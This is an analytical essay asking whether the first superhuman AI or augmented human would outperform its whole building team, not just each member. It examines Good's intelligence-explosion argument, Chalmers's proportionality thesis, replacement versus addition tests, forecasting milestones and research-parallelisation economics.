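# Whether the First Superhuman Intellect Would Outperform the Team That Built It

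## The argument and the step from one person to a team

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. The idea goes back to the statistician Irving John Good, who wrote about it several times between 1959 and 1965. The argument is that a machine better than any person at intellectual work is also better than any person at designing machines, so it can design its own successor, and the successor can do the same. Other writers have since applied the argument to people with enhanced brains. The term "superhuman intellect" covers any machine or augmented human that surpasses every individual person at intellectual work, by however small a margin.

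But groups of researchers, not individuals, build such machines, and they use computers, libraries and one another's corrections. In this report, "the building team" means the researchers who make the first superhuman intellect, together with their tools, records and computers. A machine could be cleverer than each of those researchers and still design worse machines than the team does. It would then be a valuable colleague but could not replace the team, and an intelligence explosion driven by a machine alone could not begin until a better one was built.

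### Good's inference

The version that people usually quote is the last of the three. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He needed only one more sentence to reach the explosion. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every individual person in every intellectual activity.
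2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every individual person at designing machines.
4. So an ultraintelligent machine can design a machine better than itself.
5. The better machine is ultraintelligent too, so it can design a better one still, and so on.

Line 3 follows from the two lines above it. Line 4 is harder to get. Somebody designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and a designer who is better than that somebody ought to be able to go further. If the somebody was one person, line 3 gives us more or less what we need. If it was a team of two hundred, line 3 tells us only that the machine beats each of the two hundred. To reach line 4 we have to add a premise that Good does not state:

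*Whatever designs better than each member of a team working singly also designs better than the members working together.*

Someone who outperforms every member of a team does not necessarily outperform the team. For example, a runner who covers 400 metres in 44 seconds is faster than every member of a relay team whose four runners each take 46. But over 1,600 metres the team takes 184 seconds, give or take the handovers, while the faster runner has to run all four laps and finishes well behind.

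The rule does hold for some contests. If a team of high jumpers is scored only on its best single jump, anyone who can out-jump each member also beats the team. So the missing premise depends on whether designing an intelligent machine is more like a relay or a high jump, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not settle that.

Real engineering is at least partly like the relay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions in a footnote to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that a new chip took about 400 engineers at the time. Imagine a machine that does each of those 400 jobs twice as fast as the engineer who holds it, but one job at a time. If the team divides the work perfectly and there is only one copy of the machine, the machine needs 200 times as long as the team. Those assumptions favour the team, but nothing in "surpasses any man however clever" rules them out.

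Good's definition says the machine must "far" surpass any one person, but it doesn't say by how much. A machine a thousand times better than each engineer would outperform 400 of them, even working alone. Anyone who uses the word "far" to argue that the machine would outperform the team has to say how large the margin must be, which requires knowing how much better the team is than its best member.

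### What Good wrote about money, helpers and numbers

The 1965 paper does not answer the problem about teams, but it describes in some detail the circumstances in which the machine would work. Good expected many people to contribute, writing that the machine would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small". He also expected a human instructor to do much of its early education, partly by reward and punishment. He wanted the machine to handle ordinary language well so that the instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor.

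Good also thought that until the machine existed, people and computers working very closely together would perhaps perform the best intellectual feats. His example was a chess player who supplies the imagination and uses a computer as rough paper, for speed and accuracy. This makes his definition look a little odd, because it compares the machine with a man without a computer, while on his own account the strongest designers just before the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be people with computers. He did equip the machine as well, with a large electronic computer "at its beck and call" and an information-retrieval system costing millions of dollars, which he thought would add little to the total cost.

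Good put the price of simulating a whole man at around a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and he doubted that anyone would provide the money. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary attainments, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". He gave no reason for the factor of two. At these prices, the first ultraintelligent machine would presumably have been the only one of its kind, and a team's advantage in numbers is greatest against a single machine.

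However, Good thought that designers could make up for less ingenuity by spending more money. He suggested that a well-designed machine with 10⁹ components might be capable of ultraintelligence, and so might a carelessly designed one with 10¹³. If he was right, a machine that designs somewhat less well than the team that built it could still produce a better successor if it had a much larger budget than the team, though its success would be partly due to the budget.

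Good had described the process more concretely three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby could then probably be built at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than ever before.

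The baby Newton analogy leaves out the team because it compares the machine with a single genius. The machine's makers teach it how they built it, so it starts with everything they know. The only reason given for expecting it to then do better than they did is that it is at least as clever as Newton. The team may have had no one as clever as Newton, but it had many people, and they had just succeeded in building the machine.

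The same paper contains the beginnings of a reply. Good said that machines could communicate so closely that they acted as one, which would give them an advantage over human committees, whose members have to use "the slow medium of speech". Whether to count the result as one machine or several would be a matter of definition. He did not use this advantage to argue that the first machine would outdo its designers. In a note he allowed that a brain above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries do, although he preferred other explanations for why people are not cleverer.

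Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If it did have one, he thought the main hope of an intelligence explosion would lie in specially bred men and women, and the ceiling might last only until these geniuses worked on the problem.

The earliest version of the argument, in Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), requires only a machine "that is good enough", which people could then set to designing a better one. This wording avoids the gap between outperforming one person and outperforming a team, because "good enough" can mean good enough to beat the whole building team. However, it does not indicate when the explosion would start. The 1965 definition supplies a threshold but introduces the gap.

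### Vinge's four routes

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge widened the claim to cover more than machines. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, a large network that becomes superhumanly intelligent together with its users, an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arose before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote, "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will be much more rapid."

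He supports that sentence with an analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, whereas humans can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that runs through possibilities faster still should surpass us in the same way. Perhaps it would, but a comparison between humans and evolution doesn't show how one fast thinker would compare with several thousand slower ones who share their results.

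The gap is the same for the augmented human as for the machine. An implant might make one engineer cleverer than anyone alive, but many people worked on that implant. She may well be more capable than any one of them and still be unable to replace them all.

The network is a stranger case because the superhuman entity includes its users, which already makes it a kind of team. Vinge wanted research on software that would make human teams "more effective than their component members". He believed that the computer systems of 1993 would have broken down under their own complexity if their administrators had not helped each other on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He also thought that one person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. But if a well-equipped group can count as superhuman, the building team may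 qualify before it has built anything, and its machine would then have to surpass something already greater than any one human.

Bostrom ruled out that move by definition. He used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and he expressly excluded companies and the scientific community. He granted that they can do things no individual can, but said that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community). This is a sensible way to use the word, but it has no bearing on who designs the better machine, because a company can build computers well without being an intellect or good at conversation.

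### Chalmers's formulation

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful statement of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI+" for artificial intelligence that exceeds the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for something at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His amplification premise states that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. AI+ includes people with brain implants if they are intelligent enough by present human standards, though Chalmers suspected that anything with a biological core would be at best a first stage.

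When he introduces the idea informally, he reasons that a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, and can therefore design something more intelligent than "the most intelligent machine that humans can design". He uses "humans" in two senses. AI+ is more intelligent than each individual human, but humans would design their most intelligent machine together.

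The formal version has the same difficulty. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀. He defines δ as the difference in intelligence between them, and argues that each system in the series can create another that is more intelligent by at least δ. He also assumes a measure that assigns an intelligence value to any system, which presumably includes a team. If the most intelligent person scores 100 on that measure, the building team 150 and the first AI+ 110, then AI₁ is less intelligent than its creator, δ is minus 40, and the series never starts.

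Chalmers allows in a parenthesis that, if there is no sharp borderline between AI+ and lesser systems, AI₁ can be any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator. With the numbers above, that means a machine that scores more than 150. But then he can no longer say that his opening premise, that if there is AI+ there is an AI₁, is true by definition, because a world could contain machines that score 110 and none that score above 150.

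He comes closest to closing the gap in a later section, where he tries to do without the notion of intelligence. He takes any measurable capacity G, such as programming ability, and writes G′ for the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. He assumes that we can build something with more G than we have. He also assumes that if one system in the resulting series has more G than another, its G′ is greater in at least the same proportion. The proof begins, "Let AI0 be us." Suppose that AI₁ has δ times our G, where δ is now a ratio greater than 1. Since we built AI₁, our G′ is at least as high as its G. The G′ of AI₁ is at least δ times ours, so AI₁ can build an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G, and the pattern repeats. If δ is 1.1, the series reaches 100 times our G by the 49th generation.

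The argument works whoever "us" refers to, as long as it refers to the same people throughout. If "us" means the whole building team, there is no gap between one person and a team. But the argument must then start from a stronger assumption, that the team can build something with more programming ability than the entire team has. Evidence that a machine can program better than any one person does not establish that.

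Chalmers calls the assumption about proportions the proportionality thesis, and he regards it as the most crucial one in the argument. One way it might fail, he notes, is that more intelligent systems "need not be better designers", which is close to the point about teams but not the same. In the thesis's defence, he observes that the difference between Turing and an average human seems small, yet it is the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This also compares one person with another, though it took groups of engineers to turn Turing's own insight into working computers.

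Two years later Chalmers answered 26 commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply*. To his mild disappointment, none of them had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. He did not take up the difference between a person and a team as an objection, though a few of his answers touch on it. Some critics had complained that human intelligence depends on culture. He replied that designers can build culture in by surrounding the machine with other intelligent systems or by simulating a cultural environment, though this would take more resources. That reply concedes that what takes off may have to be a society. The economist Robin Hanson had pointed to cultural and economic development as existing sources of growth in intelligence. Chalmers argued that "community intelligence" was unlikely to rise within centuries by anything like the difference between a mouse and a human. So he was willing to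 speak of how intelligent a community is, but he did not use the community as the standard that AI+ has to exceed.

Chalmers compares a machine with a team once. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so this being has certainly outperformed the team. But he uses the example to show how far speed and numbers alone might take us, and the being is far more capable than the first machine to slightly surpass the cleverest human.

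### Solomonoff's separate milestones

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) treated matching one person and matching a group as separate milestones. Its milestones included a machine with roughly the problem-solving capacity of a human in the fields it was designed for, one with roughly the capacity of the whole computer science community, and one with many times that capacity. Solomonoff allowed about ten years to get from the first of these to the second, by building ten thousand duplicates of the first machine while the price of hardware halved every four years. The duplicates provide the step from one person to a team, for which Good's argument lacks a premise. In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that ten thousand was probably too many, since the parts of one large machine would cooperate more productively than scientists who have to talk to each other.

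Duplicates were affordable in Solomonoff's scheme because the expensive training happens only once. After engineers have trained one very intelligent machine, they can transfer the contents of its memory to the next. The same is true of current AI models. To train a model, computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts human-written text well, and then adjust them further so that people or automatic checks rate its answers and actions highly. To run the model, a company loads the finished weights onto computers, which calculate a response to each request piece by piece, usually without changing the weights. Many copies of the model, called instances, can run from the same weights at once.

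### The doubts of 1998

Two people who commented on Vinge's essay in 1998 did discuss teams. The philosopher Max More accepted that machines would reach human level but doubted that anything far cleverer would quickly follow. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not used it to produce a higher level. He also argued that although a machine might think much faster than a person, people can keep up by dividing the thinking and research among a community. He thought the speed of change in the world would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed us.

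More's reply holds only if the machine's sole advantage is speed and the work can be divided. A thousand people can match one mind that runs a thousand times faster if the job splits into a thousand pieces that can be done at the same time. But if each step needs the result of the previous one, only one person can work at a time.

In his comment, Hanson instead objected to the picture of a single engineer who makes itself one per cent smarter, then uses the gain to do it again. He also rejected Vinge's suggestion that without superhuman minds software would stall at some level of complexity. Individuals may have such a limit, he said, but humanity as a whole does not, and groups already understand things, and run systems, that are beyond any one of their members. He did not show that humanity has no limit, but his much more modest observation about groups is enough to show that the missing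 premise does not hold in general. If a group can understand something that none of its members understands, a machine can surpass every member's understanding and still fall short of the group's. Whether the first superhuman intellect would fall short depends on the size of the group's advantage, which neither Hanson nor More quantified.

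## What a machine would have to do to outperform the team

Whether a machine outperforms its makers depends partly on the test. It could make a team three times as fast and still be a very poor replacement for it, and people who use the word "outperform" do not always say whether they mean speeding up the team or replacing it.

### Two tests

The replacement test compares the system working alone with its builders working without it. The addition test compares the builders' progress with and without the system's help. To drive an intelligence explosion alone, the system has to pass the replacement test.

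Suppose a team of 100 equally skilled people wants to build a better model. The job takes 900 person-months of coding and 300 person-months of research decisions, such as which experiments to run and how to interpret the results. If the people divide the work perfectly, they finish in 12 months. Now suppose they get a machine that codes as fast as 900 of them and makes research decisions as fast as two of them, so it surpasses every member of the team at both kinds of work. If the machine does all the coding and the people make all the decisions, the coding takes one month and the decisions take three, so the team finishes in four months, three times as fast as before. If the machine works alone, the coding takes one month and the decisions take 150, so the job takes more than twelve times as long as it took the team without the machine.

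A system that passes the replacement test by some factor also passes the addition test by at least that factor, unless the people slow it down. If the machine alone could finish in half the team's time, a team with the machine could do the same by leaving the work to it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, described a similar distinction in 2026 in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Cotra compares how much output a sector would lose without its people with how much it would lose without its machines. The two losses need not add up to 100 per cent. Without machinery, farm yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent, but without farmers they would fall by 100 per cent, because tractors cannot farm unaided. Machines reach what Cotra calls "adequacy" when they can produce anything at all unaided, "parity" when removing the AI systems would do more damage than removing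 the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. Chess is past supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a chess computer.

Parity is the replacement test in another form. Let T be the team's output without the machine, M the machine's output without the team, and J their output together. Removing the machine reduces output by a fraction 1 − T/J, and removing the people reduces it by 1 − M/J. The first reduction is larger exactly when M is greater than T. The addition test instead uses J/T. In the example above, removing the machine reduces output by 67 per cent and removing the people reduces it by 97 per cent, so the machine is adequate but far below parity.

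Nobody is likely to run the replacement test when it would be most informative. As Cotra points out, no company would bother to hand its research over to AI systems that could only just manage it. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from addition tests, but J/T can be large even when M is very small.

### Repeating the work or continuing it

Both tests leave the task unspecified. The team built the machine from what existed beforehand. We could ask the machine to do the same by giving it the library of ten years ago and telling it to reinvent itself. If it did this faster than the team had, it would certainly be the better designer. Good's argument requires only that the machine design something better than itself, and for that it can start from the team's finished work, including the code, the training records and any documented failed experiments. It might therefore succeed even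 if it could never have done the team's original work.

Building a successor may be much easier than repeating all the work that led to the present model, but it is also easier for the team, which starts from the same finished work and remembers doing it. The machine's time to build a successor should therefore be compared with the time the team would need to build the same successor, not with the time it took to reach the present model. Suppose the team spent ten years reaching the present model and the machine could build a successor in two. If the team could build the same successor in one year, the machine is half as fast as the team.

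A machine can be slower than the team and still satisfy the letter of Good's argument. The machine in the example designs a better machine after 151 months, but the team would have built that better machine more than eleven years earlier. If each machine designs its successor more slowly than people would have, the result is self-improvement of a sort, but not an intelligence explosion.

### Equal terms

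The two sides should have the same budget, because otherwise a worse designer with more money might win either contest. The team's budget would go to salaries and the machine's mostly to chips and electricity, so the result would depend on prices. A machine might beat the team if it costs a thousand dollars a day to run, but lose if it costs a million.

A chip that is running the machine cannot run an experiment at the same time, so in the addition test, the team without the machine should get to use the machine's chips for experiments.

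The result also depends on how long the trial lasts. In the first half of 2026, Cotra guessed that if large teams of AI agents took over all AI research, they would get catastrophically stuck and progress would stop within weeks. Such agents could be ahead of the human team after a weekend and far behind after a year.

Both sides should also have the same records and tools. The team's tools count as part of the team, so "the team without the system" still has last year's AI models and loses only the new one. If we took away every AI tool, the test might get easier to pass each year even if the machines didn't improve, because engineers who have let AI write their code for years may be slower without it than engineers who never had it.

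Finally, neither side makes its own chips or grows its own food. In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, the researcher Anders Sandberg asked how small a group could be and still develop technology indefinitely. He reasoned that as knowledge grows, people have to specialise, so a project needs specialists from more fields and the smallest group that can carry it out gets bigger. His estimate ranged from the population of a small nation to the entire world economy. The building team is far smaller than that and succeeds because it can buy what it doesn't know how to make, so a fair replacement test lets the machine buy the same things.

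Without that allowance, the test becomes far harder. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed the milestone of a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without any humans, and thought it plausible within five to ten years. In an Asterisk interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra also raised weaker versions, such as how many people it would take to sustain a given number of AI systems, and whether those people would need expertise or could just follow the machines' directions. This is close to Sandberg's question, but with machines in the group. An AI system could outperform the team that built it long before it reached any of these milestones.

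### "Necessarily" and "immediately"

If the first superhuman intellect would *necessarily* outperform the team that built it, then no possible machine could surpass each member while falling short of the whole team. The machine that needs 150 months for its decisions is a coherent counterexample, so the claim is false. But the counterexample doesn't show whether real machines would resemble it, and someone can give up "necessarily" and still think that the first superhuman intellect would very probably outperform its team. Assessing that weaker claim requires evidence about actual teams and machines.

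*Immediately* is a claim about timing. A machine might fail the replacement test on the day it first surpasses every individual and pass it later, with faster chips, more copies or further training. The machine in the example would have to work 12.6 times as fast to match the team. If its speed doubled every year, that would take about three years and eight months. In the meantime the team, with the machine's help, could finish eleven jobs of the same size and would presumably build a better machine. So the first machine to pass the replacement test may well be a successor to the first superhuman intellect, designed by people and machines together.

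### Hall's epihuman and hyperhuman machines

Several writers have tried to say how far above a single person a machine must be before it can stand in for a group. J. Storrs Hall, in *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of the 2007 book *Beyond AI*, used Greek prefixes for the stages. "Hypohuman" AI is below the human level. "Diahuman" AI is in the course of crossing the human range, and Hall thought the field was just entering that phase. "Epihuman" AI is just above the range of individual people, and "hyperhuman" AI is far above it. (He had two more terms, "parahuman" and "allohuman", for machines built to work with people and machines that think differently from them, but these do not mark a level of ability.)

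Hall suggests picturing an epihuman AI as the ten smartest people you know, with their egos removed and a hundred copies made of each, all willing to work on the same project. It could read an average book in a second, finish a college course in ten minutes and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. He thought it could earn $100 million a year or more but could not take over an established industry. He also estimated that about a thousand top people were then working on the core questions of AI. An epihuman AI could therefore improve itself about as fast as the field was improving AI, if it spent its time on that instead of earning money.

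This machine would match an entire research field, and would presumably beat any one team in it. But a machine "just above the range of individual people" is far less capable than "a thousand very bright people". Hall bridges the gap with Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing power. He predicted that ten years after a human-level AI appeared, the same software would run a thousand times as fast on hardware of the same price. A machine that had only just overtaken the cleverest person would still have most of those ten years ahead of it. If it improved at a steady rate and the work could be divided perfectly, a team of a hundred people as clever as the machine would keep its lead for between six and seven years.

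A hyperhuman AI consists of a thousand tightly integrated epihuman AIs, which makes it equivalent to about a million very bright people. Hall expected it to outperform the entire scientific community at any given task, to grasp all of scientific knowledge as a unified whole, and to improve itself significantly faster than people could. Its size lets it pass the replacement test against any team.

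Hall later gave a reason for measuring machines against communities. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, he argues that talk of runaway self-improvement confuses a person's IQ with the growing knowledge of science. A scientist's IQ stays much the same for life, and the average may even have fallen since Galileo's day because there are so many more scientists now, yet science has improved enormously. The stock of knowledge is what improves itself, and scientists carry it. He concluded that a self-improving AI would look a lot like the scientific community but run faster. By then, his example of a hyperhuman intellect had grown to 100,000 able human equivalents, each running 100 times as fast as a person, or the equivalent of ten million able people. If Hall is right, a machine has to add to knowledge faster than its makers do to start an explosion, whatever its IQ, and the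 replacement test measures whether it does.

### Bostrom's three forms and the crossover

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence by how they achieve their results. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform every existing cognitive system across many very general fields. Including this last form relaxes his 1998 position that an organisation could not be a superintelligence.

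Of the three forms of superintelligence, only the collective form outperforms the building team by definition, because it has to beat existing cognitive systems, including companies and scientific communities. Speed and quality superintelligence are defined by comparison with a human mind, so "much" and "vastly", like Good's "far", leave open whether the machine would outperform a team. None of the three definitions describes a machine that has only just surpassed the cleverest human.

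Bostrom's crossover is a closer measure of whether a machine outperforms its team. It is the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than other people's. Those other people include researchers outside the team that built the system.

However, "mainly" is harder to apply than it looks, because it can refer to the amount of work done or to the damage that removal would do. When the team and the machine in the example work together, the machine does 900 of the 1,200 person-months, or three quarters of the work, so the system has passed the crossover by the first measure. But it hasn't by the second, because the people's part takes three of the four months, and removing the people does more damage than removing the machine. Only the second measure agrees with the replacement test. Anyone who announces that an AI company has reached the crossover should say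 which measure they used.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published the most exact definitions, partly because it needs them for a mathematical model of AI progress, and has revised them several times. The *Timelines Forecast*, published with the group's AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, defined a "superhuman coder". With 5 per cent of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it had research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. On paper, the agents would do 900 times as much coding as the company's research engineers would if all of them were as fast as the best one.

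The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) made a less demanding "automated coder" the main coding milestone and set out the milestones that follow it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the automated coder as an AI that the leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the "superhuman AI researcher" in the same way. The table gives these latest wordings, with the limits on computing power from December 2025.

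| Milestone | What the system must do | Whom it must match or beat | Share of the company's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Be worth more to the leading company, for coding, than its human engineers | The whole coding staff, working without AI | 5% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Be worth more to a company, working alone, than a team of the world's best human researchers | A whole research staff, working without AI | 1% for research judgement, 5% for coding |
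| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice as much as that researcher exceeds the median one | Individual researchers | As for the superhuman AI researcher |

The automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher are both replacement tests, one for coding and the other for research as a whole. The superhuman AI researcher test is harder than the one in this report's question in one way, because the AI has to beat the best researchers in the world, and few building teams consist of those. It is easier in another way, because those researchers have no AI, whereas a real building team would still have its earlier models. Lifland and colleagues expected in November 2026 that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed progress much.

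The superintelligent AI researcher must meet the coding requirement and also be far better than the best human researcher at the company. The AI Futures Project measures gaps in ability in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's abilities vary. If the company's best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the machine must be nine above it. If research ability follows a bell curve, fewer than one person in a billion billion would be that good. Nobody ever has been, so it is hard to know what nine standard deviations would mean in practice, or how many ordinary researchers it would take to match someone that able.

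The model also shows how much the two tests can differ. In its August update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo expected AI to be speeding up human coders about 20-fold by the time the automated coder arrived, while the full model estimated 32-fold. He estimated the speed-up at the time of writing at about twofold. If these guesses are roughly right, AI could make a company's programmers ten times as productive, and the company could still be worse off with the AI alone than with the programmers alone.

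In the project's sequence, the superhuman AI researcher comes before an AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Machines would then take over AI research before any of them had surpassed every human at everything, so the team that built the first superhuman intellect would consist largely of other machines. Its being cleverer than every human would be even weaker evidence that it could outperform that team.

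### Minds that do not fit on one line

Most of these scales assume that we can rank minds by intelligence, which the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. One of their examples is Bostrom's description of a machine that reaches the human baseline, then equals humanity's combined intellectual capability, then far exceeds it. On that scale, the team that built the machine would have to fall between the first two levels.

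Chilson and Schwitzgebel take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to decide how much each should count, so one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 while another, about equally plausible, gives a very different figure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some fields, worse than ordinary people in others, and prone to odd mistakes even where it excels. An otherwise reliable image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't think such a mistake proves that the system is unintelligent, any more than optical illusions prove that people are. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that a system is good at anything else.

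If they are right, there may be no single moment at which a machine becomes superhuman. Suppose the best person scores 100 at both coding and research judgement, and the machine scores 180 and 60. If the two abilities count equally, the machine averages 120 and is superhuman. If judgement counts three times as much as coding, it averages 90 and is not. If it has to beat the best person at both, it won't be superhuman until its judgement improves, and with a longer list of abilities it might never be. Hall noticed this problem in 2007, when machines had passed the human range at chess but had not yet reached it at reading and writing. This is why he called the crossing a phase.

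Choosing what to count is partly a value judgment. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by economically valuable work, while other definitions include physical tasks such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The paper argues that each definition reflects a view about which abilities are worth having.

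Current models are uneven even within software engineering. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours, though the uncertainty ran from 5 to 66 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which discusses the same generation of models, describes demonstrations in which AI completed software tasks that would take people months or years but whose results are easy to check. Whether these models are better than a human programmer depends on what the program is for.

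A machine could be better than the whole team at designing AI but bad at judging poetry or negotiating. It would then outperform its makers without being a superhuman intellect, and Good's requirement that it surpass everyone in every intellectual activity would have been stricter than his argument needed. But a machine working alone has nobody to cover for its weaknesses, whereas a team can give each task to whoever is good at it. If the job needs ten abilities and the machine is superb at nine of them, the tenth may determine how long the job takes, as the research decisions did in the example. Weaknesses therefore do more harm in the replacement test than in the addition test, where the team can make up for them.

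The objection weakens the replacement test less than it weakens the idea of a superhuman intellect. We can find out which of two designers builds a better model in a year on the same budget without ranking their minds. We still have to say what makes one model better than another, and if a successor codes better but has worse judgement, we face the same problem of how much weight to give each ability. But the engineers can settle that in advance by choosing the tasks on which they want the successor to improve.

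An augmented human would probably be easier to compare with the team than a machine would be. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar", and an engineer with an implant would start with that familiar pattern of strengths and weaknesses. If the implant improved most of her abilities by similar amounts, people could say roughly when she overtook her cleverest colleague. They would still have to find out whether she could do without her colleagues.

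## How much a team adds to its best member

Two researchers usually get more done than one, but rarely twice as much, and the gain from each additional colleague tends to shrink. A machine twice as good as each of its makers might therefore beat a team of three but lose to a team of thirty. How much better the machine must be to beat its makers as a team depends on how quickly a team's output grows with its size.

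### Why output lags behind headcount

Two researchers who don't know about each other's work may waste effort by running the same experiment, since the second result adds little. They can avoid this by talking, but talking takes time. A team of 10 contains 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 1,000 contains 499,500. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because the people already doing the work have to train the newcomers.

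Some steps also have to wait for others. Suppose that 5 per cent of a project consists of steps that each need the result of the one before, and that a team can divide the other 95 per cent perfectly. A thousand people would then finish the project about 20 times as fast as one person. A million people would hardly do better, because the 5 per cent would still take them as long as it takes one person.

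Growth economists combine all these losses into one number, the parallelisation exponent λ (lambda). They treat a team's joint output as proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ is usually between 0 and 1. Doubling the staff doubles the output if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a mathematical model of AI research, uses the economists' nickname for λ, the "stepping-on-toes parameter".

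A lone researcher's output is 1^λ, which is 1 for any λ, so a single mind must be N^λ times as productive as one researcher to match a team of N equally able people.

| λ | Team of 10 | Team of 100 | Team of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 32 | 178 |

Good wrote that his machine would "far" surpass any man, and the table gives a rough idea of how far it would have to surpass each of its makers to outperform them as a team. A machine ten times as productive as each maker would outperform a thousand of them if λ is 0.3, but would be outperformed by a team of 22 if λ is 0.75.

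### What λ might be

Most published figures for λ are indirect. In a 1993 article, the economist Samuel Kortum reported that estimates of how strongly patents respond to research spending ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6. But a company may patent only part of what it discovers, and it can spend more on research without hiring anyone.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75, which it takes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. They had assumed the figure rather than measured it, and it's hard to see how economy-wide data could have supplied it. The formula in question is

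growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, α is a constant, and β describes how much harder progress gets as technology advances. For technology to grow at a steady rate while the number of researchers rises, the growth in S^λ has to cancel the decline in A^(−β) exactly. That happens when λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A. The historical record of the two growth rates therefore gives us the ratio of λ to β, but neither number separately.

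The published figures match this prediction. For 1930 to 2015, β is 3.1 if λ is 1, and 2.4 if λ is 0.75, so the ratio λ/β hardly changes, from 0.32 to 0.31. The same 85 years of data are therefore consistent with a thousand researchers together being worth either 1,000 lone researchers or 178.

A λ estimated for the whole economy might not apply to one team. Rival companies keep secrets and repeat each other's failures, which colleagues can mostly avoid, so the team's λ could be higher. But researchers across an economy can spread out over thousands of problems, while a team building one model has to work on the same few, so its λ could also be lower.

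### From a thousand researchers down to one

Even a perfect measurement of λ for AI companies would come from large workforces, for example from comparing 1,000 researchers with 2,000. The table extends the formula down to one researcher, a size at which nobody has fitted it.

The project in which 5 per cent of the work has to happen in sequence shows how badly this can go wrong. There, 100 people work 16.8 times as fast as one person, and 1,000 people work 19.6 times as fast. An economist who could observe only the two large teams would see ten times the staff produce 17 per cent more output and calculate a λ of about 0.07. The formula would then imply that the thousand people were worth 1.6 lone researchers, when they are actually worth nearly 20.

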